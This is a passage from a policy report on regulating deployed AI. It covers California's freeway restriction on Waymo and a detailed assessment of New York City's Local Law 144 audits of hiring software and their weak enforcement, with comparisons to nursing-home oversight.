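The DMV changed Waymo's permit to bar its cars from freeways but still allow them on city streets. The restriction will end when Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Although the order applies only in California, Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, three of which are in other states (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Nursing homes barely react when a nearby home is cited, but Waymo's cars all belong to one company and probably share the same fault.

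The closest nursing home sanction is refusing payment for new admissions, which also restricts part of a business until it improves. But a nursing home usually gets 15 days' notice and can continue the dangerous practice in the meantime, whereas the DMV acted within days and stopped the dangerous activity itself. The DMV could do this partly because passengers can take another car, while nursing home residents would have to find somewhere else to live if their home closed.

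A restriction can still do harm. If Waymo's cars are overall safer than human drivers on freeways, sending passengers back to human drivers could cause more injuries than it prevents. To judge whether it would, the DMV would need crash rates as well as a list of alarming incidents.

The California DMV can also go further and restrict or suspend a company's permit if its cars enter an area that officials have closed in an emergency, according to the department's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Another driverless taxi company, Cruise, lost both its driverless testing permit and its permit to operate, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

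Nobody knows yet whether the November order will bring lasting improvement. The DMV had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents in construction zones on 18 May, and Waymo had made corrections that evidently did not last. This pattern looks much like that of the nursing homes that went in and out of compliance.

The DMV should therefore ask for more than a description of the new software. It could have Waymo replay the recorded incidents in simulation, then test the cars at staged construction sites that the company has not seen. Nursing home inspectors cannot recreate a past mistake in this way to see if staff would repeat it. The DMV could also require the same tests after every later update, because an update can bring an old fault back.

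### Who could restrict other AI systems

Few other deployers need a permit specifically for their AI. Waymo needs one from the DMV, and the California Public Utilities Commission (2026) must also authorise its driverless passenger service. In August the commission approved Waymo's expansion into more of the state after reviewing its passenger safety plan.

Utah has similar control over its AI prescribing pilot, because the system needs the state's approval to operate. If the system made dangerous mistakes, the state could stop it from prescribing one type of medicine or send every prescription back to a doctor.

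Bank and hospital regulators have strong powers, but those powers were not designed for AI. A bank regulator can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, which could include using a faulty lending model. CMS can cut off a hospital's Medicare funding, but it would be unlikely to do so over one bad alarm system. It would need a smaller sanction, such as requiring the hospital to switch off the system until it passed a new test.

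Ordinary employers and most chatbot operators do not need a licence to use AI. A regulator would usually have to go to court to stop a harmful system, and that can take months. The Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act would not help with a system that wrongly rejects job applicants, because both deal with catastrophic risks from frontier models.

Governments could have some of the DMV's power without licensing every use of AI. A state that buys software to decide benefits claims could reserve the right in its contract to suspend individual functions and withhold payment until the supplier fixes them. Legislators could require private deployers to get permits only for uses where a mistake could kill someone or make them lose their home.

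The power to suspend an AI system is useful only if people can manage without the system. If a benefits office has dismissed the staff who used to decide claims, switching off its AI would leave thousands of people without money. A regulator would hesitate to do that for the same reason that CMS hesitates to close a nursing home. The office should therefore have a backup, such as trained staff who can decide the most urgent claims by hand, and auditors should test the backup before anyone needs it.

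## New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, which covers hiring software, is one of the few American laws that make organisations that use AI hire an outside auditor. The city council passed it in 2021, and the city has enforced it since July 2023. It is the fullest trial so far of such a requirement. Researchers have collected the published audits and interviewed the auditors, and state officials have checked how well the city enforces the law.

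### What employers must do

The law applies to "automated employment decision tools". The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) defines these as tools that use AI, statistics or similar methods to make a prediction or classification, such as a score for how well an applicant fits a job. They must also "substantially" assist or replace human discretion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists three ways to meet that condition: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion people had reached.

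The city's audit requirement can cover software that sorts CVs before anyone reads them, but not software that looks for candidates who have not yet applied. The job must be at an office in the city at least part of the time, or be a remote job attached to an office there.

An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor may not work for the employer or the tool's vendor, have helped develop or use the tool, or have a significant financial interest in either company. The city does not license auditors or keep a list of approved ones, and employers hire their own.

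The employer must publish a summary of the audit results on its website, or link to one, and state when it began using the tool. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it, and explain which qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses. The notice must include instructions for requesting an accommodation, such as for a disability, but the employer does not have to offer other applicants a human reviewer.

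Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation lasting a year could cost up to $547,500. The law is unclear on whether using one unaudited tool on 200 applicants counts as one violation or 200. Even a large fine deters an employer only to the extent that the employer expects the city to find the violation.

### The impact ratio

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups:

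impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

If a tool selects 30 of 100 applicants in one group and 18 of 100 in another, the ratio of the second group's selection rate to the first's is 0.18 ÷ 0.30 = 0.60. Federal regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule.

Ratios from small numbers of applicants are imprecise. With 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval around a ratio of 0.60 runs from about 0.36 to 1.00, so chance could only just explain the whole gap. With 1,000 in each, it would run from about 0.51 to 0.71. The city sets no specific requirement for statistical significance.

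Many tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these tools, auditors calculate the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants, then compare those shares. In *Local Law 144*, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue that this method cannot reliably detect bias because it does not capture differences across the whole range of scores. For example, if 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio of the two shares is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 18 of them are men, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.11 (2% ÷ 18%).

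### What the ratio leaves out

An impact ratio does not show whether a tool chooses good employees. With enough applicants, software that picked people at random would get a ratio close to 1. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes an AI interview app that gave a reporter 6 out of 9 for English after she had answered every question in German. If the app was equally wrong about everyone, its ratio would still be close to 1. A low ratio doesn't prove discrimination either, because applicants in different groups may differ in relevant experience.

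Auditors must report ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but they do not have to examine disability or age. Consumer Reports mentions a tutoring company that settled a federal claim alleging its software had rejected women over 55 and men over 60. An audit that met only New York's minimum requirements would not have tested for that pattern.

Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which often excludes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants. They also cannot calculate a ratio for people who have not stated their sex or race. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) analysed 116 audits published between July 2023 and November 2024 and found that 83% lacked sex or race data for some applicants.

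To see how much the missing data could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest selection rates a group could have if everyone with missing data belonged to it. In the example above, suppose 20 more people applied without stating their race. If all 20 belonged to the second group and the tool rejected them all, the group's selection rate would be 18 out of 120, or 15%, and its ratio would fall to 0.50. If the tool selected them all, the rate would be 38 out of 120 and the ratio 1.06.

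On this basis, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could test might really be below 0.8. That is a worst case, because the people with missing data probably don't all belong to one group. When the researchers instead assumed that these people had the same mix of backgrounds as other applicants, the figure was 28%.

Local Law 144 also has no pass mark. It allows an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.60 to publish the result and keep using the tool. Other laws still prohibit discrimination, but a different city agency handles those claims. The council was relying on publicity to pressure employers and help applicants decide where to apply. That can work only if applicants can find and understand the audits.

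### Looking for the audits

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tested whether applicants could find the audits and notices. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for them, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed employers about anything the students had missed.

Eighteen employers (5%) had posted an audit and 13 (3%) had posted a notice. Of the 267 that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice. Most employers in the sample hire graduates of Cornell University, so the results may not apply to shops or restaurants. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

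None of the audits explained the results well enough to help an applicant decide whether to apply. An audit does not even have to explain that a lower ratio is worse.

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over 18 months searching for audits and found them for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The city keeps no central collection of audits, and some employers overwrote old audits by posting new ones at the same web address. The law requires a new audit every year, but the researchers found 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. Some of the employers without a new report may have stopped using the tool.

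### Why a missing audit proves nothing

An employer for which the students found no audit or notice may be breaking the law. It may also not use a covered tool, or it may have emailed its notices or posted its audit on a page the students missed. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

The main difficulty is that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. Imagine two employers that buy the same program for scoring CVs:

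| Weight in the hiring decision | First employer | Second employer |
|---|---|---|
| Software's score | 40% | 30% |
| Experience | 30% | 35% |
| Interview | 30% | 35% |
| Needs an audit? | Yes | No |

Only the first employer gives the software more weight than any other factor, but both could reject the same applicant because of the same low score. The second employer doesn't need anyone's approval to treat its software as exempt, and the applicant has no formal way to challenge the exemption. An employer could also misjudge or misstate the weights, since managers may rely on a score more than the official hiring policy calls for.

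Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and some were probably right. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York, to comply with the law. So the law has changed at least one employer's behaviour, although nobody knows whether that employer's human recruiters are fairer than the software.

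Employers may also keep unfavourable audits private. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, perhaps most, tools on the market fall below that level. Several also said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it.

The employers had a reason to withhold these audits, because a low ratio could help someone suing them for discrimination, and a lawsuit could cost much more than the city's fine. Wright and colleagues could not prove that this explains the high published ratios. Some employers do publish bad results, since 53% of audits in Gerchick and colleagues' larger sample included at least one ratio below 0.8. This can be consistent with the high published ratios because one audit can contain dozens of ratios.

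### How auditors did the work

The companion study, *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), is based on interviews with 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023. Most of the auditors liked the law's aims but did not think it worked well. One compared it to a first pancake, which always comes out badly but makes the next ones better.

Auditors often had trouble getting data. Most employers rent their hiring tools from vendors, and the law places no duties on them. Some vendors were reluctant to share data they considered sensitive or commercially valuable, and confidentiality agreements between vendors and employers also made sharing harder. As a result, an auditor could be unable to do the audit properly even when the client was willing.

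Auditors also had a lot of freedom in choosing the data. One said a dishonest auditor could easily pick rows from a client's records that would produce excellent results. City guidance prohibits guessing applicants' race or sex, but auditors said this still happened, often from names. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women.

The auditors disagreed about what independence meant. Some thought they should only measure and report, while others also advised clients on how to improve their results. In some early audits, the employer used another of its own departments as the auditor, even though the city's guidance rules out auditors who work for the employer.

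*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules also do not specify whether an audit should cover only the software or the whole hiring process.

The published audits show how far this freedom extends. When an employer has too little data from real applicants, its auditor may use "test data", for which the city sets no standards. About 16% of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected used test data. In some of these, the auditor had created applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores don't measure how the tool treats people, and they will usually give every group a similar result.

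An employer can also rely on data from other companies that use the same tool. It must normally contribute its own data, but a first-time user does not have to. Pooling helps small employers that have few applicants, but it can hide a problem because employers set different cut-off scores and hire for different jobs. Readers also often cannot tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit.

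In the interviews, one auditor said the law had prompted clients to document their AI systems and discuss them with staff for the first time. That may lead to better decisions, but neither study measured whether hiring became fairer.

### The state's check on the city

In December 2025 the New York State comptroller published an audit of how the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper reports that the comptroller called the enforcement system "ineffective".

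The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. These involved the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how employers posted the results, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt of DCI, a consulting firm that sells these audits.

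The gap is large, even though the 17 problems may have come from fewer than 17 companies and nobody has established that each one broke the law. Part of the reason seems to be that the department did not use the "Enforcement Workbook" it had for such reviews or ask the city's technology office for help, though it could have.

The department had also picked the 32 companies from lists of published audits compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. It therefore checked employers that had made some effort to comply, and could not detect an employer that used a covered tool and published nothing.

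The department relied mostly on complaints to find those employers. The comptroller's staff tested this system by calling 311, the city's general helpline, to complain about hiring tools. Three quarters of the calls did not reach the department. In one case, the operator told the caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The city did not record most of the test calls as complaints about hiring tools.

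Even a caller who got through might have had little to report. The department asks for the name and type of the tool, but an applicant may know neither, particularly if the employer has broken the law by not giving notice. The department received very few complaints and had not tried to find out why.

Wright and colleagues thought the law let the department investigate only after a complaint. The comptroller concluded that the department could investigate without one but rarely did. For example, it could have followed up on federal discrimination cases involving hiring software. It also did not routinely check whether employers had renewed their audits.

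### The city's reply and what changed in 2026

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The first point is weak because a department that receives few complaints and rarely looks for violations would have little evidence either way. The second is more reasonable, since investigating thousands of employers would be expensive, but it doesn't explain the failure to review 32 published audits properly, which would not have been expensive.

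The department accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It agreed to fix the handling of complaints, check whether employers renew their audits, consult the technology office, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the comptroller had found. The accepted changes should improve the review of cases that reach the department, but they will do less to uncover employers that disclose nothing.

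The department has since become tougher overall. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November client note from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that Commissioner Sam Levine has brought an enforcement-oriented approach from the Federal Trade Commission, and that the department has more money and staff. The added resources weaken the argument about limited resources, but more enforcement overall doesn't necessarily mean more checks on hiring software. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published their study in 2025, and the comptroller described such actions as rare.

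New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires research into how these tools affect employees. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that the city was developing a more concrete strategy for regulating AI's effects on workers and consumers.

According to Washington Legal Foundation (2026), changes to the Illinois Human Rights Act that took effect in January 2026 prohibit employers from using AI in a discriminatory way and require them to give notice when they use AI. The Illinois rule bans the harmful result, whereas Local Law 144 only requires employers to measure and publish it.

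### Which failures nursing homes share

Several of New York's problems resemble findings about nursing homes, but some of the most serious do not.

| Problem in New York | Closest nursing home finding |
|---|---|
| The department found one problem where state auditors found at least 17 | Federal teams found deficiencies that state inspectors had missed |
| Most test complaints never reached the department | New Jersey put nearly a quarter of complaints in the wrong category |
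| Some employers kept their audits private | Homes failed to report 43% of falls with major injury |
| Auditors disagreed about how to do an audit | Inspectors disagreed about which rule a home had broken |
| Many yearly audits had no visible successor | States missed the 15-month limit for inspections |
| The department did not check that employers had fixed problems | Seven of nine state agencies did not always verify corrections |
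| Employers hire their own auditors | None; the closest evidence is from factories in Gujarat |
| Vendors can withhold data from auditors | None |
| An audit can use random scores or other companies' data | None |
| Employers decide whether the law covers them | None |
| An employer can publish a bad result and change nothing | None |

The comptroller's review closely resembles a comparative inspection. State nursing home inspectors missed about a quarter of deficiencies, but the city did much worse. If all 17 of the comptroller's findings were real and included the one the city found, the city missed 16 of them, or 94%. Both offices reviewed the same published audits, so the gap probably reflects the quality of their reviews, though nobody has checked the comptroller's judgement.

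Unpublished audits are harder to detect than unreported falls in nursing homes, because the city has no equivalent of the hospital bills that reveal those falls. Auditors know which clients withheld results, but Local Law 144 does not require them to tell the city.

Nursing homes that take Medicare money must accept inspections. New York City has no such leverage over employers, and it has no register of those that use hiring tools. More frequent or less predictable checks would therefore do little about employers that the city does not know are using these tools.

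The lack of a pass mark also limits what New York can show about other audit schemes. Nursing homes have to correct their deficiencies, but New York has not tested whether employers would improve their hiring tools under similar pressure.
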